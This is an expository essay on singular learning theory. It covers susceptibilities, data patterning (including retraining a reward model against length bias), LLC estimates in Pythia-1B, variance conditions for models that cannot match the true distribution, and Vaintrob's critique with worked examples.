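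Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters, most of which appear to have a clear theme. The clusters separate asterisks used for multiplication from those used for formatting, and they group together different variable names that follow a multiplication sign. As a check, the researchers compared the clusters with features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that others had trained to split a model's internal activity into simpler parts. They found a matching feature for 259 clusters. The features came from a model with 70 million parameters, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the match rate.

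Their explanation for the clusters uses linear algebra. They put the probability of each next token in each context into a matrix and split it into modes by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns. A susceptibility is a first derivative, so it is linear in the change to the data, and a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. Nobody can compute the modes of real text exactly, so the claim that each cluster reflects a dominant mode remains a hypothesis.

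The clusters remained recognisable in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but when the team searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. They suggest several possible reasons, including the difficulty of sampling in more dimensions. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, a 2026 paper on percolation and granular materials, uses a similar sampling method and checks it mainly by looking at plots of the loss.

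### Choosing data to change what a model learns

If susceptibilities predict how a model responds to a change in its data, one can also work backwards from a desired response to a change in the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this patterning. They collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, so that a small change dh in the data changes the chosen averages by χ dh. To find the smallest dh that produces a desired change in the averages, they multiply that change by the pseudo-inverse of χ, a standard tool for solving linear equations with many solutions.

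In the experiment on the three-million-parameter model, the loss on tokens linked to the induction circuit was multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and four models were trained with each weighting. With weight 0, induction heads almost never formed. With weight 4, they formed earlier and often numbered three instead of the usual one or two. The result fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because the selected tokens include many of the repeated phrases that an induction circuit learns to predict.

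In a harder test, a model had to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. Two rules gave the same label to every string in the training data. Nested accepts only correctly nested strings, while Equal-Count accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. How a model classifies strings such as "))((", which were not in the training data, shows which rule it has learned.

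Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that affect the LLC of the two solutions differently, and generated more of them. Adding almost-nested strings raised the LLC of Nested models but barely changed that of Equal-Count models, as intended. They then trained 100 models, all of which learned Equal-Count, and average accuracy on the left-out strings fell from 0.310 to 0.004.

They designed another set to raise the LLC of Equal-Count. Accuracy rose to 0.497, as they wanted, but the LLC fell for both solutions, more so for Nested. The intervention therefore worked by a mechanism they had not predicted. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. The w⁴ example above shows how badly such an approximation can fail.

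Wang, Donoway and Murfet later applied patterning to a reward model with nine billion parameters. A reward model scores a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model to give better ones. Many reward models give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers. The team computed susceptibilities for 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reweighted the pairs, and trained the reward model again. The table shows its accuracy on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. In RM-Bench's Hard questions, the wrong answer is longer or more formatted than the right one.

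| Test | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gain on Hard questions roughly matches the best published result for a competing method, 13.2 points. But the team used RM-Bench losses to choose the weights and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and strength of the intervention, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. A simpler scheme that reweighted pairs only by length did much worse. The method does not use the LLC, and the function A is just the loss on a set of benchmark questions.

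The team also found a data error through the susceptibilities. In 2,504 further pairs, a processing step had cut off both answers, leaving two identical texts. The loss on such a pair is log 2 whatever the weights are, so all these pairs had the same susceptibilities. The team removed them before the main analysis.

### Why Wang and Murfet say they need the theory

Wang and Murfet write, "We need singular learning theory for two reasons". One is that it provides the LLC, which determines which solution the posterior favours when several have the same loss. The other is that it provides the framework of posteriors and free energies in which they define susceptibilities.

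The framework consists of definitions, and the derivation above uses them without any theorem about singularities. The claim about the LLC does need a theorem, the free energy formula, which Wang and Murfet cite without using any step of its proof.

Experimenters do rely on the formula's conditions, and the bracket task does not quite meet them. The formula compares minima of the loss, which here is minus the log probability of the correct label. The labels follow a fixed rule, so no finite weights make the loss exactly zero. Once a model classifies every string correctly, scaling up its last layer lowers the loss further. Strictly, neither solution is a minimum unless one limits the size of the weights, and then the minimum can lie on the boundary of the allowed region. A reader can find this problem with calculus, but would probably have to ask a theorist whether the comparison of λ is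 still valid.

Wang and Murfet also state that nobody has proved the hypothesis that ordinary training finds the solutions the posterior favours, though they say their experiments support it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out a related limit of susceptibilities in general: they describe a posterior around the current weights, rather than what a network does when training continues.

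A proof matters more for one step in estimating susceptibilities. A susceptibility is defined using the population loss, which nobody can compute, so Baker and colleagues substituted the training loss in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, Elliott and Murfet have since used ideas from singular learning theory to prove that the resulting estimate converges to the right value as nβ grows without limit and β goes to zero. The experiments used this substitution before the theorem justified it.

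In a separate paper, Elliott and Murfet warn users of patterning that an estimated matrix can be close to χ while its pseudo-inverse is far from the pseudo-inverse of χ. If a pattern has a true strength of 0 but an estimated strength of 0.001, the true pseudo-inverse ignores it, but the estimated one multiplies it by 1,000. Ridge regularisation, a standard correction, limits this amplification. Wang and colleagues report the warning but use the uncorrected pseudo-inverse, and they do not test whether the correction would change their results.

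### What the estimates measure in a large model

Murfet argued to Filan that people will use the LLC if it keeps matching structure found by other methods, which supports judging it by experiments like these. By that standard, it has done well in the three-million-parameter model, but the evidence from a larger model is mixed.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied Pythia-1B at all 154 published training checkpoints. They first identified a bracket-matching circuit by intervening on the network. They then measured the geometry around each of the network's 144 components (its attention heads and other main blocks) and compared it with the effect of removing that component.

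They found that the usual sampling method, with its standard pull towards the trained weights, moved each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. With a pull strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. They therefore confined their own samples to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same.

They also compared each estimate with the value that ordinary curvature would give. For a quadratic loss with second derivatives μᵢ, that value is the sum of what each direction contributes under the pull:

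λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμᵢ/(nβμᵢ + γ),

Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and a pull of γ = 300 for the small transformer. At these settings, a direction needs a second derivative of 10 to contribute 1/4, which is half of the 1/2 it should contribute. Directions with second derivatives far below 10 contribute about μᵢ/20 each, so the estimate is close to a sum of curvatures and does not count directions as λ does. Deriving this formula requires only a Gaussian integral, which is one reason to take seriously Vaintrob's claim that results of this kind are thermodynamic and not singular.

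On the other side, Hoogland and colleagues report that the LLC showed clear stage boundaries in their linear regression model, while standard measures of curvature did not. Ji and colleagues also confirm that a sampler that moves further from the trained weights picks up effects beyond curvature.

In Pythia-1B, changes in total curvature correlated with changes in the components' causal effects (median rank correlation 0.51), but most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The estimate closest to λ, which counts constrained directions, was more specific to each component. It tracked changes in causal effect across all components taken together, but not the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

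Murfet's argument can justify using the LLC estimates without a proof, but it does not show that they measure λ. Estimates that are useful because they match known circuits may match them for reasons unrelated to the free energy formula. An experimenter who wants to apply the formula, for example to predict which of two solutions the posterior favours, still has to know whether the estimate is close to λ.

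### Who wrote the papers

Murfet, a trained algebraic geometer, co-wrote the papers above on stages, refined LLCs, clusters and patterning, and the paper that introduced susceptibilities. According to the contribution statement in the paper on stages, he had the original idea of dividing training by degeneracy, and Susan Wei advised on the assumptions behind LLC estimation. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, the geometer who later helped Hitchcock and Hoogland, is also thanked in that paper for his comments.

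These papers therefore show that the experiments can be described and checked without algebraic geometry, but not what a team without a geometer would have produced. Such a team could have read the free energy formula and thought to look for plateaus, but it might also have chosen worse questions or misused the estimator in ways that Murfet or Wei would have noticed.

The work on Pythia-1B, by three members of the computer science department at the University of California, Los Angeles, offers a partial comparison. They took the definition of λ from Watanabe and the estimator from Lau and colleagues, and they found a fault in how experimenters had been using the estimator. Their main theoretical result about λ is that it equals half the rank of the derivative of the model's predictions with respect to a component's weights, provided that rank is constant near the trained weights. This follows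 from a theorem in multivariable calculus. The assumption of constant rank fails for the crossing lines, where the derivative of ab has rank 0 at the origin and rank 1 at every other best parameter.

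## Models that do not contain the true distribution

Experimenters apply the free energy formula to language models, although no setting of the weights reproduces the distribution of human text exactly. When the model cannot match the true distribution, Watanabe's proof of the formula depends on relatively finite variance, a condition that someone who learned the theory from synthetic examples may never have had to check.

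### Keeping the noise below log n

Let f(x, w) be the loss of w on a data point x minus the loss of a best parameter w₀ on the same point. The average of f over the true distribution is K(w). A model has relatively finite variance if some constant c satisfies

E[f(x, w)²] ≤ c · K(w) for every w.

nKₙ(w) is the sum of f over the n samples. Its mean is nK(w), and under the condition its standard deviation is at most √(c · nK(w)). The parameters that matter most to the free energy have nK(w) around 1, so the noise there is also around 1 and is one of the bounded terms. If the condition fails, f can vary substantially between samples even at parameters whose excess loss is almost zero. The noise can then grow like a positive power of n, which eventually exceeds log n.

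Realizable models satisfy the condition because probabilities sum to one. The average of e^(−f) over the distribution p(x|w₀) is the total probability under w, which is 1. If p(x|w₀) is also the true distribution, then

K(w) = E[f] = E[f + e^(−f) − 1],

and for small f the last bracket is about f²/2. So K is about half of E[f²], and any c a little above 2 works near the best parameters. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.6, K is 0.0204 and E[f²] is 0.0415.

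When the model does not contain the true distribution, the average of e^(−f) need not be 1, and the discrepancy can cancel the f²/2 term. Regular models still satisfy the condition, because K rises quadratically in every direction and f² cannot rise faster. Watanabe writes in his review that the condition fails in general for a model that is both singular and unable to match the true distribution, which describes a network trained on text.

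### A fair coin and two wrong models

Suppose a model allows only two probabilities of heads, 1/4 and 3/4, and the coin is fair. Both have an average loss of ½ log(16/3), or 0.837 per flip, so K is zero at both. But every head raises the log-likelihood of 3/4 relative to 1/4 by log 3, about 1.1, and every tail lowers it by the same amount. After n = 10,000 flips, the number of heads minus the number of tails has a standard deviation of 100, so the two log-likelihoods typically differ by about 110, while log n is 9.2. After a million flips, they typically differ by about 1,100, while log n is 13.8.

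No constant c can satisfy the condition here, since E[f²] = (log 3)² ≈ 1.2 where K = 0. More generally, if w₁ and w₂ are both best parameters of any model, the condition requires the average squared difference between their losses to be zero. All best parameters must therefore give the same distribution, as Troiani and Murfet remark. Swapping two hidden units of a network does not violate the condition, because the swapped network makes identical predictions.

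This failure undermines comparisons of complexity. Suppose that each probability comes from a whole region of weights, with λ = 1 for the region that gives 1/4 and λ = 2 for the region that gives 3/4. If the two regions made the same predictions, the simpler one would be favoured by a factor of about n, which is 10,000 to 1 at 10,000 flips, or 9.2 in natural log units. With the coin, the regions' log likelihoods also differ by a random amount, typically about 110 in either direction. Ignoring the bounded terms, the simpler region is favoured on about 54% of datasets at 10,000 flips and 50.5% at a million.

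Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, worked out what replaces the formula when there are finitely many best distributions and the condition holds around each. The average free energy over datasets is

E[Fₙ] = nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + bounded terms.

For two distributions, μ is the standard deviation of the difference between their losses on one observation, divided by √(2π). For the coin, μ = 0.44, which lowers the average free energy by 44 at 10,000 flips. The average falls because the posterior can concentrate on whichever distribution happens to fit the data better, and the larger of two random quantities with mean zero has a positive mean.

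Here λ̂ and m̂ are averages of λ and m over the regions, weighted by how often each region dominates, and λ̂ is not an estimate. In the example with λ = 1 and λ = 2, λ̂ approaches 3/2. The usual theory takes the smallest value, 1, which is still the correct exponent for the volume of low-loss parameters. Resolving the singularities of K correctly would therefore give 1, which is the wrong coefficient of log n.

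Nagayasu and Watanabe also give an example with a single sigmoid unit, which computes a smooth step. The function to learn rises from 0 to 1, stays flat, and falls back to 0. One step can match the rise or the fall, but not both, so there are two best parameters, which are mirror images and give different predictions. In simulations with 100 to 600 samples, the difference between the measured free energy and the value from their formula stayed bounded.

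Exact ties like this require a symmetry or a coincidence, but near-ties behave the same way until the sample size n is large. If the average losses of two coin-like distributions differ by 0.001 and the difference on a single sample has a standard deviation of 1.1, the standard deviation of the summed difference exceeds its mean until n is about 1.2 million.

### One best distribution is not enough

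A coin model can violate the condition only if two probabilities of heads tie for best. If the best available probability is not the true one, the loss has a nonzero slope there, so K grows in proportion to the change in probability and f² in proportion to its square. With richer data, the condition can fail even when the best distribution is unique, as *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) shows using points in the plane.

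In his example, the data follow a standard normal distribution centred on the origin. The model is the same distribution centred on (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)), with one parameter a. The squared distance from that centre to the origin is 1 + a⁴, so K = a⁴/2 and the only best parameter is a = 0. Near a = 0, the curve of centres follows the unit circle so closely that moving along it hardly changes the loss, but it does change the predictions, and E[f²] is about a². E[f²]/K is therefore about 2/a², which grows without bound as a approaches 0.

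To leading order,

nKₙ(a) = na⁴/2 − √n · aξ,

where ξ is a standard normal random number determined by the sample. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = (ξ/(2√n))^(1/3), where nKₙ is about −0.6 · |ξ|^(4/3) · n^(1/3). With ξ = 1, this lowers the free energy by about 13 at 10,000 samples and 60 at a million. Since λ is 1/4, the term λ log n is only 2.3 and 3.5.

An LLC estimate would also be wrong here. The population loss has λ = 1/4, but with ξ = 1, a million samples and the standard β, the estimator gives about −4 when measured from a = 0 and about 1/2 when measured from the minimum of the training loss, near a = 0.08. The training loss is approximately quadratic at that minimum, so 1/2 is its correct learning coefficient.

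Watanabe introduced the renormalizable condition to exclude such cases. Let D(w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(x|w₀) to p(x|w), which is the average of f over the best distribution instead of the true one. The condition requires a positive constant A such that, near the best parameters,

L(w) − L(w₀) ≥ A · D(w).

This condition requires the loss to rise at least in proportion to how far the predictions move. In the realizable case, the two sides are equal with A = 1. In the example, the left side is a⁴/2 and D is about a²/2, so no A works. Since D is about half the average of f² for small f, the condition is nearly equivalent to relatively finite variance. Watanabe proved that his usual learning curves hold under it, even for singular models that do not contain the true distribution.

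### The half of the formula that survives

In both examples the noise lowers the free energy, and a short argument shows that on average it never raises the formula's value by more than a bounded amount. The quantity log ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw is a convex function of Kₙ, and the average of Kₙ over datasets is K. Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, then gives

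E[Fₙ] ≤ nL(w₀) − log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

The integral on the right is not random, and for analytic K its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus bounded terms. So the formula is still an upper bound on the average free energy, even if the variance condition fails.

An upper bound on the free energy is enough for some purposes. Troiani and Murfet assume relatively finite variance to bring λ into their bound on the Solomonoff distribution, but Jensen's inequality makes that assumption unnecessary if the bound only has to hold on average over datasets. Comparing two regions of weights also requires a lower bound on the free energy, and both examples violate the lower bound that the formula would give.

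### Minima that are not global

Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient by treating a small ball around the chosen weights w* as a separate model. Their free energy formula for the ball assumes relatively finite variance inside it. Realizability implies this condition only when w* itself gives the true distribution. They write that it is "unclear how reasonable it is to assume" the condition for networks trained on real data.

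A model that contains the true distribution can have the same problem at a local minimum elsewhere. Adding to Watanabe's curve a separate region of parameters that includes a distribution centred on the origin makes the model realizable, but a = 0 is still a local minimum, and the noise near it still lowers the free energy by a multiple of n^(1/3). This matters for phase transitions, because a transition to a region of lower loss starts from a minimum that is not global.

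Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) met the problem in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which extends the formula to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Regret, the shortfall from the best possible average reward, replaces the loss. Their theorem assumes that no single run can have negative regret, which is true, for example, if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy. An optimal policy has zero average regret, so under this assumption every run has zero regret and the variance is zero. They prove that a version of relatively finite variance follows at every global minimum. At a degenerate local minimum that is not global, they write, the condition "must be verified".

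Elliott and colleagues trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. Later it learned to head for the cheese, and the estimated LLC rose sharply as the regret fell. The early policy is not optimal, so their theorem does not automatically cover it, but the observed rise does not depend on the theorem. They point out that a version of the formula that uses the exact regret instead of its estimate from data holds at every local minimum, and that their LLC estimator targets this version. An estimate can therefore describe the volume around a policy correctly even where the prediction about the posterior fails.

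Even where the condition holds at both minima, the sample size at which the posterior switches between them is random. In Murfet's example, with learning coefficients of 5 and 4 and a loss difference of 0.01, the two regions were equally probable near n = 650. If the better region contains the truth and the two distributions are close, the variance of f is about 2 × 0.01. The noise in the log odds at n = 650 then has a standard deviation of about 3.6, while the loss and complexity terms that balance there are each about 6.5. Elliott and colleagues account for this noise by using the losses measured on the data in their comparison.

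### Where the extensions stand

How much recent theorems assume depends on whether they concern the shape of K or the behaviour of data. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove both kinds. Their version of the lower bound on λ from the Hessian's rank holds at any local minimum of an analytic loss. Their other main result bounds the number of small balls needed to cover the loss functions available near a best parameter, and it assumes realizability. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) also assumes a realizable model throughout. Troiani and Murfet's statement of the free energy formula, from September 2026, still assumes relatively finite variance.

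Applied papers are less explicit about these requirements. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) introduces the LLC "under some technical hypotheses". Cullen and colleagues compare solutions that memorise with solutions that generalise. The assumptions they list with their formulas include independent samples, smoothness and a positive prior, but not the variance condition. A reader who relied on that list would have no reason to test for a tie.

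### Which steps needed geometry

A statistician could have found the condition without algebraic geometry. It compares the mean and the variance of a sum. Learning theorists use an inequality of the same form, the Bernstein condition, to prove that some learning methods improve at a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Proving the formula under the condition is harder. Watanabe's proof divides f by u^k in the resolved coordinates, and he remarks that this step needs both the condition and the resolution theorem. Without resolution, a statistician who knows the volume law still has the upper bound from Jensen's inequality but lacks the matching lower bound.

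Later extensions mostly build on Watanabe's theorem. Nagayasu and Watanabe split the parameters into one piece for each best distribution, apply the earlier theorem to each piece, and add up the results. Their new √n term comes from the central limit theorem, and the value of μ for two distributions is an integral taught in a first course in probability. A statistician could have written that paper by citing Watanabe's theorem. The extension to reinforcement learning draws more on geometry. Elliott and colleagues use a standard central limit theorem for samples that do not all come from the same distribution, but they describe their assumption about regret as the condition under which good coordinates for the true regret also work for its estimate. People who think in resolved coordinates are more likely to ask whether the same coordinates work for both.

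It is much easier to notice that an application breaks the condition, provided one knows that the condition exists. For the coin, one only has to check whether two equally good solutions make different predictions. For Watanabe's curve, one compares the powers of a in two Taylor expansions. In a trained network, an experimenter could compare the mean and the mean square of the loss differences as the weights move away from w*, although using trained weights in place of the true minimum would make the result less precise.

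Elliott and colleagues also report a gap in Watanabe's own treatment of the noise. To show that the random functions converge, his 2009 book treats the set of all functions below a fixed bound as compact, which would mean that every sequence in it has a convergent subsequence. But the functions sin x, sin 2x, sin 3x and so on never exceed 1, and no subsequence of them converges uniformly. Limiting how fast the functions can vary, as well as how large they can be, fixes the problem. Elliott and colleagues credit Rohan Hitchcock with noticing the gap and correcting it, which took functional analysis but no algebraic geometry.

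## Vaintrob's argument that large networks need different mathematics

An experimenter could in principle check for relatively finite variance. Dmitry Vaintrob, a former mathematician who now works on the theory of learning, objects to relying on the free energy formula even where its conditions hold. He makes this case in a 2025 note, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT stands for singular learning theory). He accepts the theorem that, for a fixed network and data distribution, the formula is right once n is large enough. But he doubts that n is ever large enough for a network of realistic size.

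One of his reasons is that Watanabe's expansion keeps the number of parameters fixed while n grows. Large networks have so many parameters that Vaintrob thinks the error at realistic n could be exponentially large in something like the parameter count. His other reason, which Erdil had also raised in 2023, is that λ depends on the exact shape of the population loss. A small change in that loss, such as the error from approximating a polynomial with sigmoid units, usually gives flat directions some curvature, and the limiting λ is then close to the regular value, d/2. He calls the argument that the theory is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models.

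Vaintrob does not think these reasons are conclusive, because worst-case bounds in physics are often far too pessimistic. He therefore asks whether any singular model approximates a real network's loss well enough to predict Bayesian learning at the sample sizes people use.

### A direction with almost no curvature

Both reasons apply to the two-parameter loss K = x² + s²y², where y lies between −1 and 1. λ is 1/2 if s is exactly 0, because the loss then doesn't depend on y, and 1 for any other s, however small. The lower bound on λ from the Hessian's rank jumps in the same way, because a curvature of 10^(−12) adds as much to the rank as a curvature of 1.

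The measured coefficient changes gradually. The x direction contributes 1/2. Let t = nβs². The y direction contributes t times the average of y² under a density proportional to e^(−ty²), which is

1/2 − √t · e^(−t) / (√π · erf(√t)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. For s = 0.001 this gives:

| nβ | t | Contribution of y | Measured coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.503 |
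| 10⁶ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10⁸ | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An experimenter working at nβ = 10⁴ would report 1/2, which is the learning coefficient of a slightly different loss and not the λ in the theorem. The number is still useful because it correctly describes how the low-loss volume scales at that tolerance.

In the free energy formula, the y direction contributes ½ log n, which is 4.6 at n = 10,000. Its exact contribution at β = 1 is 0.003, and the formula's bounded terms account for the difference. Those terms stay bounded as n grows, but they can grow with the number of parameters. With 1,000 such directions they come to about 4,600, so someone who ignored them could misjudge the odds between two regions by a factor of e^4600.

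Statisticians have long had a parameter count that changes smoothly. Muta and Imaizumi describe one such count, MacKay's effective dimension, which is the sum of μ/(μ + ε) over the eigenvalues μ of the Hessian. If ε = γ/(nβ), where γ is the strength of the pull towards the trained weights, half of this sum is the curvature value that Ji and colleagues compared with their estimates for Pythia-1B.

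Some degeneracy survives a modelling error. Suppose the network that multiplies its input by ab has to learn a small number s instead of 0. K is then proportional to (ab − s)², and the best parameters form a smooth curve instead of two crossing lines. But λ is still 1/2 rather than 1, because one can still multiply a by any nonzero number and divide b by it. Vaintrob accepts that the architecture leaves corrections of this kind but considers them small. Murfet told Filan that he also finds scaling symmetries uninteresting by themselves, so both give little weight to the degeneracy that is most certain to survive.

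### Modular addition

Vaintrob's first example comes from *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023). Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. One of the paper's networks learns to add two numbers modulo a prime P. The input has 2P entries, all zero except two that mark the numbers to be added. Each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the input, and the P outputs are scores for the possible answers.

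Rubin and colleagues use mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the influence of many parts on one part with an average. When the hidden layer is very wide and the output weights are suitably small, the posterior splits into independent and identical distributions, one for each hidden unit. Each unit then depends on the others only through two averages, which measure how similarly the hidden layer responds to different inputs and how much error remains. Each average determines the other, so the physicists solve for both together. For modular addition, this reduces the whole network to one equation in one unknown.

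With little data, the weights of every unit fluctuate around zero. As the data increase, some units switch to weights that help with the task while the rest keep fluctuating around zero, much as droplets form in a vapour. Eventually all the units switch. Rubin and colleagues can calculate where the transition begins.

Vaintrob concludes that if the hidden units are independent draws, the leading term of the free energy is the number of units times an integral over one unit's weights. That integral depends on the whole distribution of weights, so the shape of K near a single best parameter doesn't determine it. He adds that the result is not a rational number, whereas λ always is.

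The point about rationality is weak. At t = 1 in the example above, the measured coefficient is 0.7537…, a value involving e and the error function, yet the singular formula is exactly right for that loss in the limit. Proportionality to the number of units does not distinguish the theories either. Using singular learning theory, Cullen and colleagues found λ = 100 for a network of the same design with 10 hidden units, so each unit contributes 10. The theories differ in how each unit's contribution changes with n. In the mean-field account it can change sharply at the transition, while in singular learning theory λ stays constant for a given solution.

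Rubin and colleagues also replace sums over the training data with integrals, which they say "washes out" the difference between training and test performance. Their main calculation therefore explains how features form more directly than it explains generalisation. The modular addition network is also a shallow quadratic model, and in a 2026 post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob lists such models among the exceptions for which a version of the singular description is true and useful.

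### A matrix with no gap

Vaintrob considers his second example more damaging. In it, a network must reproduce a fixed matrix M as the product of two trainable matrices. Engineers do something similar in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), where they train a product of two thin matrices in place of a full weight matrix or alongside it. If all other weights stay fixed, the free energy depends only on the singular values of M, which measure the strength of its separate patterns.

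The singular theory makes a definite prediction when some singular values are exactly zero and n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value. λ can depend strongly on the rank of M. If the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs all equal an even number d, λ is 3d²/8 when M is zero, according to a result that *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* cites. When M has full rank, λ is d²/2. For d = 1,000, the two values are 375,000 and 500,000.

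Real weight matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero. Vaintrob says most of their singular values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose α is 0.4 and a theorist treats every singular value after the 500th as zero. This approximation requires n to be much larger than 1/s² for the 500th value and much smaller than 1/s² for the 501st. These two limits differ by 0.16%, so no n satisfies both, and moving the cutoff doesn't help.

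Vaintrob reports that the singular prediction gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, but he leaves out the calculation. A simplified loss with one square for each singular value makes the claim plausible. Let K be the sum of i^(−0.8) · yᵢ² over 4,096 parameters, each between −1 and 1. By the crossover formula, the measured coefficient rises from about 250 at nβ = 50 to about 435 at nβ = 100, whereas any choice of cutoff would give a constant coefficient. The estimate reaches the true λ of 2,048 only when nβ is large enough to make even the weakest directions detectable.

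The example is weaker evidence about whole networks. Vaintrob calls the step from LoRA to a factorisation with everything else frozen "sketchy", and he acknowledges that the important effects might come from the part of the spectrum that doesn't follow a power law.

### Learning zero

The 2026 post uses an example meant to be as favorable as possible to the singular theory. A network with one input, one output and 128 tanh units has to learn the zero function. Its output is the sum of aᵢ · tanh(bᵢx), so it has 256 parameters, and x follows a standard normal distribution. The network can represent the zero function exactly, and the loss is truly singular.

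Vaintrob expands the output in Hermite polynomials, which suit normally distributed inputs, so the loss is the sum of the squared coefficients. For typical weights between −1 and 1, the k-th squared coefficient falls roughly like e^(−π√k), because tanh becomes infinite at a distance of π/2 from the real line in the complex plane. A term this small has no visible effect until n is about e^(π√k), so the number of visible terms grows like (log n)². He argues that the measured coefficient grows in the same way, which makes the free energy grow like (log n)³ instead of log n. His sampling experiment agreed, though he warns that sampling at low temperatures is delicate.

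Vaintrob took the true λ to be 64. If every aᵢ is zero, the 128 input weights are free and the other 128 parameters are constrained, so λ is 128/2. He concluded that observing the true λ would take an astronomical amount of data.

The value 64 was wrong. Benjamin Gerraty, the Melbourne doctoral student who worked with Murfet on the exceptional divisor, pointed out the problem in a comment, and Watanabe emailed Vaintrob about it. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes the exact formula that he and Aoyagi published in 2005. For H hidden units, with q the whole-number part of √H,

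λ = (H + q² + q)/(4q + 2).

For H = 128, q is 11 and λ is about 5.65.

Scaling shows where the smaller value comes from. Suppose every input weight is at most δ. The coefficient of x^(2p−1) in the output is proportional to the sum of aᵢ · bᵢ^(2p−1), so its size is about δ^(2p−1). Require the first q of these sums to cancel to within √ε, and choose δ so that the next term, of size δ^(2q+1), is also about √ε. The volume of such parameters is

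δ^H · (√ε)^q / δ^(q²),

and substituting δ = ε^(1/(4q+2)) gives Watanabe's expression as the exponent. With no cancellation the exponent is 64, Vaintrob's figure. One cancellation lowers it to 21.7, two lower it to 13.4, and eleven give 5.65. A twelfth would raise it slightly.

Calculus is therefore enough to prove that λ is below 64. Aoyagi and Watanabe resolved the singularities to prove that no other arrangement gives less than 5.65. Vaintrob replied in the comments that he had taken the value from memory and that the correction did not change the fundamental issue.

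### How much the correction matters

At width 128, if the measured coefficient is about half the number of visible terms, reaching 64 would take 128 odd terms, the last of which has index 255 and becomes visible around n = 6 × 10²¹. Reaching 5.65 takes about 11 terms, the last of which has index 21 and becomes visible around n = 2 million. This estimate ignores constants, but the required n falls from beyond any dataset to an ordinary dataset size. Vaintrob's quadratic curve should then flatten near 5.65, which he could check by sampling further.

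His argument is stronger at larger widths. About √H terms have to become visible, so at width 10,000 the same estimate gives n of about 2 × 10¹⁹. Even where the measured value settles near λ, the posterior may be far from the most singular parameters. At width 128, the typical input weight shrinks only as n^(−1/46), so halving it takes about 70 trillion times as much data.

Gerraty objected that the argument needs λ to grow with width. In a two-layer linear network, λ stops growing once the hidden layer is wide enough, so the amount of data required need not grow exponentially with width. For example, with one input and one output, K is proportional to (a₁b₁ + … + a_Hb_H)², and λ is 1/2 at every width. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and said that activation functions with few terms in their power series behave similarly.

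Vaintrob's calculation also favours his case by using a single input. A function of one variable has only one cubic term, but with 100 inputs there are 171,700. A network of width 10,000 could use up its hidden units long before it had learned all the low-degree terms, which do not require extremely high precision. He expects messier data to widen the gap between the singular prediction and reality, but gives no comparable calculation for many inputs.

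### The other side

Nobody replied to the 2025 note in the LessWrong thread *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*. The closest thing to an answer, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet, had appeared that April. It breaks the distribution of text into patterns of different strengths and shows, under certain assumptions, that patterns below a threshold don't affect LLC estimates. An estimate therefore describes the geometry of a simplified distribution, and β works as a "resolution dial". In the two-parameter example, an estimate at nβ = 10⁴ would describe the geometry of the loss with s = 0.

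When strong and weak patterns are well separated, this answers the objection about exactness. If their strengths follow a power law, many patterns are only partly visible at every setting of the dial, and the estimate never levels off at a constant value. When a commenter raised the paper, Vaintrob said he liked it but it was not an effective theory in his sense. The paper simplifies the data and then describes the landscape by geometry alone, whereas he wants a theory of how large numbers of weakly constrained directions combine.

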